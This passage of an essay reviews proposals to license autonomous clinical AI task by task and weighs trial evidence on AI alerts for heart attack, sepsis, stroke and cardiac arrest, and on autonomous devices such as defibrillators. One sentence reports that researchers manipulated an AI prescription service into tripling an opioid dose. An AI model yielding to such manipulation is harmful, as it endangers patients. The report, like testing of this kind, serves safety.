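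Prasad replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. For years, Emanuel himself dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035. TecnoAndroid attributes his change of mind to reading Wachter's manuscript. These financial interests do not make the arithmetic about review wrong, but they matter more where the authors used judgment, such as in deciding which unfavorable studies were too old to count.

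In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and a co-author ask for less. They accept that doctors who use AI "may be a perfectly good way to deliver medicine" and ask for a willingness to experiment with putting AI in control. Topol and Ranji also want tests in real care, so they could support such experiments without accepting the forecast for 2030.

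## The case for granting autonomy one task at a time

In April 2026, four months before the JAMA article on autonomous AI, Emanuel and Wachter published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in the same journal with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania. Although Emanuel and Wachter disagree about how medicine will end up, they jointly propose that the government license AI systems much as it licenses doctors. A system would earn permission for a named task by showing that it can do the task well, and would have to keep showing it.

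The physician and futurist Bertalan Mesko also supports this middle view. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) wants AI to have as much autonomy as "the evidence and safeguards justify". He expects narrow uses to come first, and perhaps another decade to pass before AI prescribes across many diseases.

### How a system would earn a license

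Bergman explained the framework to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors.

The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty exams. This is a stricter standard than doctors face, since most of those who score below the median still pass. Even so, it may not exclude many systems. Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026), in *Passing is not entrusting*, write that language models already pass medical licensing exams, yet cannot come to the bedside at 3 a.m. for a patient in shock. A doctor who passes has also spent years in medical school and on hospital wards, so a high score gives less assurance about software than about a doctor.

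The second stage is therefore more important. The AI would work in the clinic like a new doctor in residency, with clinicians reviewing its cases, and would have to perform adequately over a set number of patients. Bergman also wants health systems to test software on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends an earlier step in which the software runs silently alongside usual care, so that the hospital can check its output before any decision depends on it.

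A system that passed would get a license for a defined set of tasks in that setting. It might be allowed to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It could resolve some routine cases immediately but would hand over anything that looked serious or fell outside its scope. The license would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

A regulator might also need to withdraw a license before it expired. Bergman and his co-authors build on *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), which proposes a disciplinary process. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a licensing board would investigate complaints, retest the system every year with updated tests and review its results with patients. The board could put the system on probation, require the developer to fix it, or suspend or revoke its license. A hospital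 could also switch off a system that missed local quality targets.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds two safeguards. The hospital would reassess the software after any material change to the system, its use or its patients. Someone outside the team running the software, such as a patient organization or safety office, could also demand a review.

### How this differs from licensing a doctor

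The table compares a US doctor's route with the one that the two proposals together would create for AI.

| Step | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | Medical degree and a pass on the USMLE | Score at or above the human median on the USMLE |
| Supervised practice | Residency, usually three to seven years | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope | Nearly all of medicine, though hospitals limit which procedures each doctor performs | Named tasks, for named patients, in one setting |
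| Renewal | Periodic, with continuing education | Every one or two years, with new tests and performance data |
| Discipline | State board can fine, suspend, revoke or order retraining | Board can impose probation, require fixes, suspend or revoke |

The narrow scope makes the AI's license more like that of a physician assistant, who works under an agreement with a doctor. A family doctor may legally attempt almost anything because regulators rely on her to recognize when a case is beyond her ability. They can't yet rely on software to do that.

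The comparison fails because software can treat far more patients than a doctor can. Suppose a doctor picks up a bad habit that harms 1 patient in 500. If she treats 1,500 patients a year, she harms three of them. If a faulty update causes harm at the same rate in software with a million patients, it harms 2,000. The company can withdraw the update, but only after someone notices the problem.

An AI therefore needs a longer supervised record than a resident. If a system makes no serious errors in 1,000 supervised cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the doctor with 1,500 patients would make four or five serious errors a year, while the software with a million patients would make 3,000. The number of supervised cases should grow with the number of patients the license will cover.

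Doctors also change slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains that developers update generative models often, and that each update can change how the model behaves. A model that passed its exam in January may be quite different by June. A regulator could license a particular version and require the company to try each update on a few patients first. If only 1% of the million patients received the faulty update before someone caught it, it would harm 20 people instead of 2,000.

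### Choosing the first tasks

Adams reports that Paul Testa, chief medical information officer at NYU Langone Health, thinks AI could adjust blood pressure drugs without a clinician. Testa's reasons are that the decisions follow well-established guidelines and rely on objective readings that patients take at home. The guidelines give reviewers a standard for judging the AI's decisions, and the readings make the AI less dependent on which symptoms a patient thinks to mention.

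The arguments about emergency care and insulin also suggest that a good first task is one whose errors a clinician can reverse and whose results quickly give the AI and its supervisors feedback on mistakes. The evidence required should also depend on the stakes. According to Kallur, the AMA's October guidance calls for a more rigorous review when failure would have worse consequences.

Adjusting blood pressure drugs meets the criteria well. Testa says patients can take six to nine months to reach their target, largely because each small change in dose requires more contact with the clinic. Software could change the dose as soon as home readings justified it, and lower it again if they fell too far. Some errors are harder to detect or undo. A patient who faints may break a hip, and certain blood pressure drugs can harm the kidneys or raise potassium to dangerous levels without affecting the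 home readings. A license could therefore require regular blood tests and exclude patients with kidney disease.

**Renewing a stable prescription** looks like the safest of the three tasks. Penn LDI describes refills of long-term medicines as high-volume work with less risk than diagnosis or surgery. But a prescription is only stable if nothing has changed, and Mesko points out that the patient's kidney function may have worsened or another doctor may have added a drug. The software may not detect these changes unless the patient mentions them.

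Patients may also have reasons to mislead an autonomous system. In March 2026, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). A fixed list of permitted drugs would prevent the most harmful prescriptions. One of Utah's pilots, for example, allows only acne treatments applied to the skin.

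The main weakness of autonomous prescription renewal is slow feedback. Nobody may measure anything until the patient's next visit, so a harmful prescription could continue for months. Frequent home readings make many mistakes in dose adjustment easier to catch, even though adjusting a dose sounds riskier than leaving it alone.

**Chest pain in an emergency department** is the least suitable for autonomy when treated as a single task. The ECG and troponin result are objective, but much of the rest depends on the patient's account. Guidelines cover how to treat a blocked artery but are less help in recognizing one, since most of the Swedish patients with a blockage did not meet the standard ECG rule. If the software sends a man home with a blocked artery, nobody can restore the heart muscle he loses, and the hospital may never hear about it if he dies elsewhere.

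One part of the task, paging the catheter team, is much better suited to autonomy, because a doctor can cancel the page and the images soon reveal a false alarm. A license could let the software page the team but not send patients home.

### Why urgent tasks come last

In general, these criteria favor decisions that can wait. A decision is urgent when the patient is about to suffer permanent harm, so getting it wrong usually causes permanent harm too. Treatments that have to work fast can also be dangerous. When a woman suddenly can't speak or move her right arm, a clot-dissolving drug may save her speech if a clot is blocking an artery in her brain, but it may kill her if the artery has burst. High blood pressure, by contrast, usually does its damage over years, which leaves time to correct a bad dose.

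The first licenses would therefore save patients weeks or months of waiting, but decisions in which minutes matter would stay with clinicians the longest. The early stages would offer little to someone who supports autonomous AI because emergency patients can't wait.

However, a task can suit a machine even if some mistakes can't be undone. A person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without a defibrillator shock, so the harm from waiting is at least as permanent as the harm from a mistaken shock. A regulator should compare how severe and how frequent the two errors would be, and not rule out a task just because one of them is irreversible.

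### Narrow permissions may widen

Critics of autonomous AI can object that a narrow license won't stay narrow. Suppose a state lets software renew blood pressure pills. The software works well, so the company asks permission for it to adjust the dose, then to choose the drug, then to treat heart failure. Each request adds little to what the software already does, and nobody ever decides whether AI should run a cardiology clinic.

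A licensed system is meant to be able to earn further permissions, but the danger is that permissions will widen faster than the evidence justifies. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, shows how the law could encourage this. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the bill, a state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a two-year provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board.

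These rules would make autonomy easy to gain and hard to take away. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* argues that the two-thirds rule protects entrepreneurs from "turf wars" with established professions. But the rule would block restrictions based on evidence of harm just as effectively.

The bill would also license a company as a provider of care, whereas the AMA would authorize an AI system for one clinical function. The AMA's approach would probably be better at keeping the scope of autonomy from widening, because a company would have to present evidence for each function it wanted to add.

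Bergman and his co-authors can make a similar reply. Their license covers a defined scope and expires, so the developer has to prove again that the system is safe. If the license were permanent, the regulator would have to prove that the system was dangerous. In the same Penn LDI discussion, Bressman urges states to set clear standards themselves rather than leave that to developers.

This doesn't fully answer critics who want a permanent limit. *Beyond the Exam* argues that some decisions must remain under human authority however capable AI becomes, because no test can show that software is accountable in the way a doctor is. The framework sets no obvious end point, which may be why Emanuel and Wachter could both put their names to it, even though Wachter considers Emanuel's later argument "too techno-optimistic". They could add a list of decisions reserved for humans without changing the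 rest, but they would have to justify it on grounds other than accuracy.

Bergman's example raises a more practical problem. Once a clinic with no doctors depends on an AI, suspending the AI's license would send patients back to waiting weeks or driving for hours, so the regulator would be under pressure to leave a doubtful system running. A clinician must also be available to take the cases the AI hands over. The proposal could address this by requiring a backup, such as a contract with doctors who work remotely, before the regulator grants a license.

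### Licensing may delay the benefits

Supporters of faster adoption have the opposite complaint, that patients will suffer while AI systems go through exams and supervised practice. The emergency doctor who wrote the Los Angeles Times article and has joined a medical AI company cites heart failure. Only 1% of people with the disease get the recommended combination of drugs, and more than half die within five years. The federal government has asked companies to develop AI that would manage heart failure independently.

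Bergman shares this concern. He argues that AI which only helps existing clinicians cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the number of clinicians still limits the number of patients treated. He sees autonomous systems as the only way to add capacity. If Emanuel is right that a lack of rules is holding back real-world tests, a licensing process could bring autonomous AI to patients sooner than leaving the rules unsettled would.

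Supervised practice need not take long either, because software can work in 50 clinics at once, while a resident sees one patient at a time. If a clinician needed five minutes to review each case, ten clinicians could review 10,000 cases in about two working weeks. Learning what happened to the patients would take longer, perhaps weeks for a change in blood pressure and years for a missed cancer, which is another reason to start with tasks that give quick feedback.

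Setting up the system could cause a longer delay. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard have made a similar proposal. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they accept their plan would need extensive research, public and private money, and new organizations with both medical and technical skill. AI companies are lobbying for a national license, arguing that state-by-state approval slows innovation, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

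Emanuel's August article suggests a further objection to his own framework. If doctors make care worse by overruling a more accurate AI, a license that still requires their approval for prescriptions would leave patients with worse care. During the supervised period, the clinic could test this by recording every change its reviewers made and following what happened to the patients. If the changes did more harm than good, the clinic could ask the regulator to drop the approval requirement for that task.

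## Whether faster alerts to clinicians save lives

The case for letting AI act alone in emergencies depends on faster treatment saving more lives. Most of the evidence comes from systems in which software alerts a clinician, who then decides what to do. Trials of these alerts can measure how much an earlier warning helps patients, but not whether the software could safely act alone.

### What delay costs

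Heart muscle dies fastest in the first hours after an artery closes, so each minute of delay does more harm early on than later. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that the risk of death is about three times higher when treatment takes more than 90 minutes.

Delay itself probably doesn't triple the risk of death. A man who arrives in cardiac arrest needs resuscitation before anyone can open his artery, so he gets the procedure late. He is also more likely to die, so a simple comparison counts deaths caused by his condition as effects of the delay.

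Menees and colleagues (2013), in *Door-to-Balloon Time and Mortality among Patients Undergoing Primary PCI*, studied nearly 97,000 US patients during a national effort to speed up treatment. Between the first year and the last, the share who waited more than 90 minutes fell from 40% to 17%. If the long waits themselves had tripled the risk of death, deaths in hospital should have fallen from 4.8% to about 3.6%, but they fell only to 4.7%. Hospitals may also have started treating sicker patients, which would hide some of the benefit of faster treatment.

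Doctors often treat the sickest sepsis patients first while those with milder symptoms wait, so a simple comparison of death rates could make delay look harmless or even helpful. Researchers adjust for how sick each patient was, but only as far as the medical record shows it. After such adjustments, *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) found that the odds of death rose by 4% for each hour that New York hospitals took to complete the first treatments. If 200 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, an hour's delay would add about 6 deaths.

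The evidence is clearest for stroke, because researchers have compared patients who got a clot-dissolving drug with similar patients who did not. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity on the effects of intravenous thrombolysis with alteplase* (Emberson et al., 2014) pooled nine randomized trials. The table gives the share of patients who had little or no disability three to six months later.

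| Time from first symptoms to treatment | With the drug | Without the drug | Extra good outcomes per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 33% | 23% | 10 |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35% | 30% | 5 |
| More than 4.5 hours | 33% | 31% | 2 (possibly chance) |

The drug helped patients most when they were treated early. Looking only at patients who got the drug hides this benefit, because about a third did well however long they waited. But those treated early would have done worse without the drug, probably because people with severe strokes get to the hospital sooner. The drug did not reduce deaths overall, so faster treatment mainly spared patients from disability.

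### Alerts for heart attacks

In the ARISE trial at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, researchers randomly assigned 43,234 emergency and ward patients to have their ECGs read with or without AI. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* that when the AI detected a heart attack, the hospital's system notified the cardiologist on duty. The alerts cut the median time from arrival to opening the artery from 96 minutes to 82.

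The alerts shortened the longest waits more than the median wait. The slowest quarter of emergency patients waited more than 137 minutes without the alerts and more than about 90 with them. The AI probably helped most with heart attacks that doctors would otherwise have been slow to recognize. However, when the researchers measured times from the ECG and included ward patients, the difference between the medians shrank to less than 6 minutes. An AI that reads ECGs can't speed up anything that happens before the ECG, so part of the 14-minute gain in the median may be due to chance.

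The alerts did not change overall survival. In the AI group 1,153 patients died, compared with 1,127 in the control group, a difference well within chance. Fewer patients died of heart disease in the AI group (85 compared with 116), but faster treatment of blocked arteries can't explain most of that gap. Only 77 patients in the AI group had a heart attack with a blocked artery. At the death rate in the US hospitals, about four of them would have died, so opening their arteries sooner could not have saved 31 lives. The AI group also had 57 more deaths from other causes. Chance, or differences in how doctors recorded the cause of death, seems a more likely explanation for the gap in heart disease deaths than faster treatment.

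The trial was too small to show whether the saved minutes prevent deaths. If faster treatment prevented one in ten deaths, it would save less than one life among 77 patients. To detect such an effect, a trial would need many thousands of heart attacks, and therefore millions of ECGs.

AI also improved the efficiency of care more often than patients' health in 11 other heart trials reviewed in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025). Health improvements, such as fewer deaths, were often small or significant mainly in subgroups.

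### An alert that reduced deaths

One of the trials in that review, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024), did reduce deaths. Its model used an ECG to estimate how likely a patient was to die, rather than to detect heart attacks. The patient's doctor got a warning when the score was above the 95th percentile for the general population. About 10% of the hospital patients scored that high because they were sicker than the general population.

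The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Allowing for chance, the reduction in the risk of death could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the risk was 31% lower with the alerts. The researchers had planned that comparison in advance, and if the alerts worked, the effect should be larger in this group because only high-risk patients triggered them.

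The alerts probably worked by making doctors look again at patients who were sicker than they seemed. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group, though the researchers say they have not established exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Among high-risk patients, only 0.2% died of heart disease with the alerts, compared with 2.4% without them, or roughly 2 deaths instead of 19 in a group of about 800. Across the whole trial, the alert group had about 50 fewer deaths, so heart disease in high-risk patients explains only about a third of the difference. In the control group, a high score also predicted death from cancer and sepsis. The ECG may therefore have worked as a general sign of serious illness, and doctors who looked again may often have found problems that had little to do with the heart.

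This is probably the best evidence that an AI alert can save lives, but it comes from one research group, and 13 of the authors may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. It also provides little evidence about whether treating patients minutes sooner saves lives, because the alert seems to have helped by drawing attention to patients at risk. The ARISE alerts, by contrast, mostly sped up care for patients whom doctors would have treated anyway.

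### Cardiac arrests on the ward

Patients on ordinary wards often have abnormal breathing, pulse or blood pressure for hours before a cardiac arrest. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested DeepCARS, a Korean program that turns four routine vital signs into a risk score from 0 to 100. During 2023, 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions at Inha University Hospital reached the alert threshold of 95. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these cases. The researchers called these cases the AI-guided group and the other 1,497 "usual care".

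Fifteen patients in the AI-guided group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 31 in the usual-care group. After adjustment for age, severity on admission and other differences, the risk of an arrest was 46% lower in the AI-guided group, and the risk of dying in the hospital was 35% lower.

However, the software sent an alert for every patient in both groups. The study compared patients whose alerts led to action with patients whose alerts did not, and patients had to survive long enough to get a response to be in the first group. If a man's heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed him, he would presumably be counted in the usual-care group, even if a nurse was on her way.

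This alone could produce the whole result. Suppose the responses did no good, and 15 of the 46 arrests happened before staff could respond. All 15 would count against usual care. The other 31 would divide in proportion to group size, with about 15 in the AI-guided group and 16 in usual care. The totals would then be 15 and 31, as in the study. Park and colleagues' survival curves have a similar flaw, because they measure time from the response for the AI-guided group but from the alert for usual care.

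Staffing may also have affected the comparison. The hospital's rapid response team worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about a third of the week. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many usual-care patients came in when the team was off duty. Those patients may have done worse because fewer staff were available, regardless of the software. The researchers also lacked data on the patients' other illnesses.

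One finding does support the alerts. Arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within 4 hours. These patients had all survived until the response, so early arrests can't explain the difference. But staff may have responded late because a patient had just got worse, or because the alert came at night. Employees of VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, co-wrote the study. A randomized trial under way at several hospitals should provide better evidence.

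A better comparison is between hospitals that have an alert and hospitals that don't have it yet. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a US study of this kind at 19 hospitals, which introduced the Advance Alert Monitor system at different times. Nurses working remotely reviewed its hourly risk scores. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running. The researchers estimated that it prevented 3 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. Early arrests are counted the same way in both groups, because patients are grouped by whether the system was running rather than by whether anyone responded.

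Still, the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, and Park and colleagues point out that the program also reorganized teams and added staff. The extra nurses may have prevented some of these deaths, and a hospital that bought only the software might not get the same benefit.

### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis seems an ideal target for software, since its early signs are easy to mistake for a minor infection and antibiotics are cheap. The table compares four warning systems. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic model, which was built into a widely used record system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. TREWS, a machine-learning alert, prompts a clinician to confirm that the patient may have sepsis. Taj and colleagues review both TREWS and a randomized trial of an AI flag that also notified the emergency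 pharmacist. The fourth system uses a simple rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state. Arabi and colleagues (2024) tested it on Saudi wards in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*.

| System | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Its alerts with the actual diagnoses in 38,455 hospital stays | It flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right |
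| TREWS | 6,877 patients with sepsis, by whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours | Risk of death 19% lower with prompt confirmation |
| AI flag with pharmacist notification | 598 emergency patients, assigned at random | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 |
| Simple rule | 60,055 patients on wards that introduced the alert in random order | Risk of death in hospital within 90 days 15% lower |

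In 1,000 hospital stays, the Epic model would raise about 180 alarms and find 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis. That count overstates the model's value, because doctors had already begun treating many of the 22. An alert can speed up treatment only for patients whom the model flags and whose doctors have not given antibiotics in time, and these were only 7% of all patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so the figures describe the version hospitals used at the time.

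The TREWS result has the same weakness as the Korean one, because clinicians' responses to the alert determined the groups. A doctor is more likely to confirm sepsis quickly when a patient has a high fever and an obvious infection. An elderly man who is only slightly confused may get no confirmation and may be more likely to die anyway. The researchers adjusted for severity, but the benefit still looks too large to come from speed alone. TREWS was associated with about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Based on the New York estimate of about 6 more deaths per 1,000 for each hour of delay, treatment would have to start more than five hours sooner to save that many.

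The pharmacist trial is smaller but gives a fairer comparison. The alert saved 42 minutes, and patients in the alert group spent an average of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. On the New York estimate, saving 42 minutes would prevent about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, or roughly one among the about 300 who had the alert. The trial was therefore far too small to show an effect on deaths.

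The large, randomized Saudi trial found fewer deaths. Its rule is simple enough for a nurse to work out in her head, so the benefit must have come from checking every patient and alerting someone rather than from sophisticated prediction. An AI might do better, but a hospital should consider how many lives a simple rule would have saved before crediting AI with all the lives its alerts save.

### Strokes

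Some strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Specialists can often remove the clot with a catheter, in a procedure called thrombectomy. Stroke software checks CT scans for these blockages and sends alerts to the stroke team's phones, often before a radiologist has opened the images.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested the software at four stroke centers in the Houston area, which switched it on in random order. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. The odds of living independently three months later were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

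A small benefit is still likely, because removing a clot faster reduces disability. These centers already had specialists on call, so a small hospital that has to transfer its stroke patients might save more time. An early alert could get an ambulance moving before the doctor there received the scan report.

### Alarm fatigue

Clinicians who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Lin and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Lin's team thinks ARISE worked partly because its alerts were usually right. About 90% of the AI's heart attack alerts were correct, compared with 13% for the ECG machine's built-in program.

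AI could also prevent false alarms that doctors raise themselves. *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025), a summary from the American College of Cardiology, describes a study in which researchers ran Queen of Hearts on stored ECGs from 1,032 patients for whom doctors had called in the catheter team. The false activation rate was 42% with standard triage and would have been 8% with the AI. But doctors already suspected a heart attack in all of these patients. Among the Swedish patients with any chest pain, half of the same model's alarms were wrong.

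Predicting cardiac arrests is much harder. DeepCARS flagged 63 admissions for every one in which an arrest followed, and it missed 24 of the 70 arrests on the wards. Staff took no extra action within 24 hours on about half of the alerts, and 98% of those patients did not have an arrest. Nurses who ignored an alert were therefore nearly always right, and would learn from experience to ignore later ones.

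Letting software act on its own alerts would solve the problem of clinicians ignoring them, but an alert that is correct only once in 63 times would be a poor reason to move a patient into intensive care automatically.

### Where the saved minutes go

Time saved early on helps the patient only if it isn't lost at a later step. Suppose software detects a woman's stroke ten minutes sooner, at 2 a.m., and the specialists need half an hour to drive in. If the alert gets them on the road ten minutes earlier, her treatment can start ten minutes earlier, but not if the only procedure room is occupied for the next hour.

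Patients can also miss the benefit of a correct alert if the hospital doesn't follow it up. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), Tsai, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 13,631 ward patients in Taipei to care with or without an AI alert for a weakly pumping heart. Doctors ordered the ultrasound scan needed to confirm the condition for only 231 of the 629 patients flagged in the alert group, and 79 of those scans led to a new diagnosis. Diagnoses rose from 1.1% of all patients without the alerts to 1.5% with them, but deaths within 30 days were about the same, at 4.5% and 4.3% respectively. Patients who never had a scan could not benefit from a diagnosis, and for those who did, 30 days was probably too short for heart drugs to make much difference to survival.

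Taj and colleagues conclude that an alert's benefit seems to depend as much on who receives it and what they do next as on the model's accuracy. The more successful systems alerted someone who could act, such as the cardiologist on duty, a pharmacist who could prepare antibiotics or a nurse whose job was to review risk scores.

Faster alerts are most likely to save lives when nobody has recognized the emergency and an effective treatment is ready. In ARISE, doctors without the AI already opened half of the arteries within 96 minutes, so the AI could remove little delay. The Swedish patients with blocked arteries typically waited more than six hours. An alert that brought one of them to the catheter laboratory five hours sooner would save as much time as the AI in ARISE saved for about 20 typical patients combined.

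## Systems that already decide without waiting for a clinician

Some medical systems act on their own, unlike a hospital alert, which can help the patient only after somebody responds to it. The table describes four such systems for which researchers have measured patient outcomes.

| System | Input | Decision rule | Action | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | The heart's electrical signal | Heart rate above a set limit for a set time, with checks on the type of rhythm | Paces or shocks the heart | A cardiologist chooses the settings and reviews the recordings later |
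| Voice AI for insulin | Blood sugar and insulin doses that the patient reports | Dosing rules that a clinician has approved | Tells the patient the next dose | The clinician can see the data and change the rules |
| Retinal screening | Two photographs of each eye | A neural network looks for signs of diabetic damage | Refers the patient or advises another test in a year | An eye specialist examines anyone referred |
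| daGOAT | More than 140 clinical measurements | A risk score sorts patients into three groups | Prescribes a drug, at a dose that depends on the group | The doctor or patient can change or refuse the prescription |

### Defibrillators that act within seconds

An implantable defibrillator is a small device that a doctor places under the skin of the chest and connects to the heart with a wire. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient passes out within seconds, and without CPR the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% a minute. There is no time to consult anyone, so the device goes through these steps alone:

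1. It measures the time between heartbeats. If most of the latest beats, typically eight out of ten, are faster than a set limit, a timer starts.
2. If the heart is still racing when the timer runs out, the device checks where the rhythm comes from. A rate that climbed gradually, or beats with their normal electrical shape, suggest exercise or a problem in the upper chambers, which doesn't need a shock. At very high rates the device usually skips this check.
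3. For many rhythms, it first tries a short burst of rapid pacing, which is painless and often restores a normal beat.
4. If pacing fails or the rhythm is too dangerous to try it, the device charges for several seconds, checks the rhythm again and delivers a shock.

Implantable defibrillators work well enough on their own to save lives. Bardy, Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Amiodarone or an Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator for Congestive Heart Failure*, randomly assigned 2,521 patients with heart failure to a defibrillator, a heart rhythm drug or a placebo. After five years, about 29% of the defibrillator group had died, compared with 36% of the placebo group. This is stronger evidence for letting a machine act alone than any of the AI alerts can provide, because the defibrillators gave shocks without a clinician's approval.

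Defibrillators also make mistakes. The most common is giving a conscious patient a painful shock in response to a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the heart's upper chambers. Waiting longer before acting could prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also delay treatment for patients in ventricular fibrillation, who need a shock quickly.

Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) tested this trade-off in the MADIT-RIT trial, described in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. Boston Scientific made all the defibrillators and funded the trial.

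| Setting | When the device starts treatment | Treated wrongly | Treated correctly | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more | 105 (20%) | 114 (22%) | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate (500 patients) | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more, and never below that | 21 (4%) | 45 (9%) | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed (486 patients) | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 26 (5%) | 27 (6%) | 21 (4.3%) |

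Both new settings prevented about three-quarters of the wrong treatments. More surprisingly, correct treatments also fell. The groups were alike and should have had about the same number of dangerous rhythms, but the delayed devices treated far fewer of them, and deaths did not rise. Most of the rhythms that the conventional devices "correctly" treated would probably have stopped by themselves.

The effect on deaths is less certain. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 15% to 76%. With the delayed setting it was 44% lower, a borderline result that could be due to chance. Wrong shocks alone can't explain the difference in deaths between the conventional and high-rate groups. The conventional group had 18 more deaths, but a shock was the first wrong treatment for 20 of its patients, compared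 with 11 in the high-rate group. Unnecessary pacing may also do harm, since it can turn a tolerable rhythm into a dangerous one.

*Impact of Programming Strategies Aimed at Reducing Nonessential Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Therapies on Mortality* (Tan, Wilton and colleagues, 2014) pooled six studies, including MADIT-RIT, and also found that defibrillator settings designed to avoid unnecessary treatment cut deaths by about 30%.

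So a device that acts as fast as it can may do worse than one that waits a few seconds to be more accurate. But this doesn't support human review, because the device used those seconds to collect more heartbeats, and no doctor could have studied the trace in 12 seconds. The trial also suggests that the right delay depends on the danger, since even the delayed setting allowed only 2.5 seconds above 250 beats a minute.

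### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

The insulin trial in which patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, instead of more than 56, tested a much slower kind of decision. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, gave 16 patients with type 2 diabetes an Amazon smart speaker running software the researchers had written. Another 16 patients had their doses adjusted by their own clinicians and got a speaker that only reminded them to fill in a log.

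A clinician chose the starting dose, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose before the software could give any advice. Each day the patient spent about two minutes telling the speaker how much insulin they had taken and what their blood sugar was before breakfast. The software then applied the rules and told them their next dose. The rules were based on a guideline that calls for, for example, about 10% more insulin when a reading is between 140 and 180 mg/dL and 10% to 20% less when it is below 70.

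| Over eight weeks | Voice AI | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients who reached target blood sugar | 13 of 16 (81%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Average change in blood sugar before breakfast | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |
| Episodes of severely low blood sugar | 0 | 0 |

The improvement probably occurred because the software changed the dose about once a week, whereas patients in usual care averaged 1.3 visits during the whole trial.

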